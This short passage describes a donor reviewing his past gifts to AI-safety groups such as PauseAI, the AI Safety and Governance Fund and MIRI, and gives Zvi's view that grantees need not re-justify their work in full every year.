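Dickens publicly reviews his past donations. A year after his 2024 gifts to two PauseAI organisations, he counted the lack of visible results from protests as weak evidence against protests, but he had not expected quick results and had since found better evidence that protests work. He also now thought that PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns, which he had first overlooked, might be its most valuable work. Earlier, he had given $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund to test which messages about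 AI risk persuade people. He liked that project but was less sure about the next one, so he did not give again. He gives MIRI some extra credit because he has rated it highly for ten years and expects an opinion he has held that long to last.

Zvi would not make every group prove itself again each year, because constantly having to justify their work takes people's time and pushes them towards projects that are easy to explain. If the research group has done what it said it would, the donor can keep the second review short and ask mainly what has changed: who has left, who else now pays for the work, and what the next $50,000 would buy.
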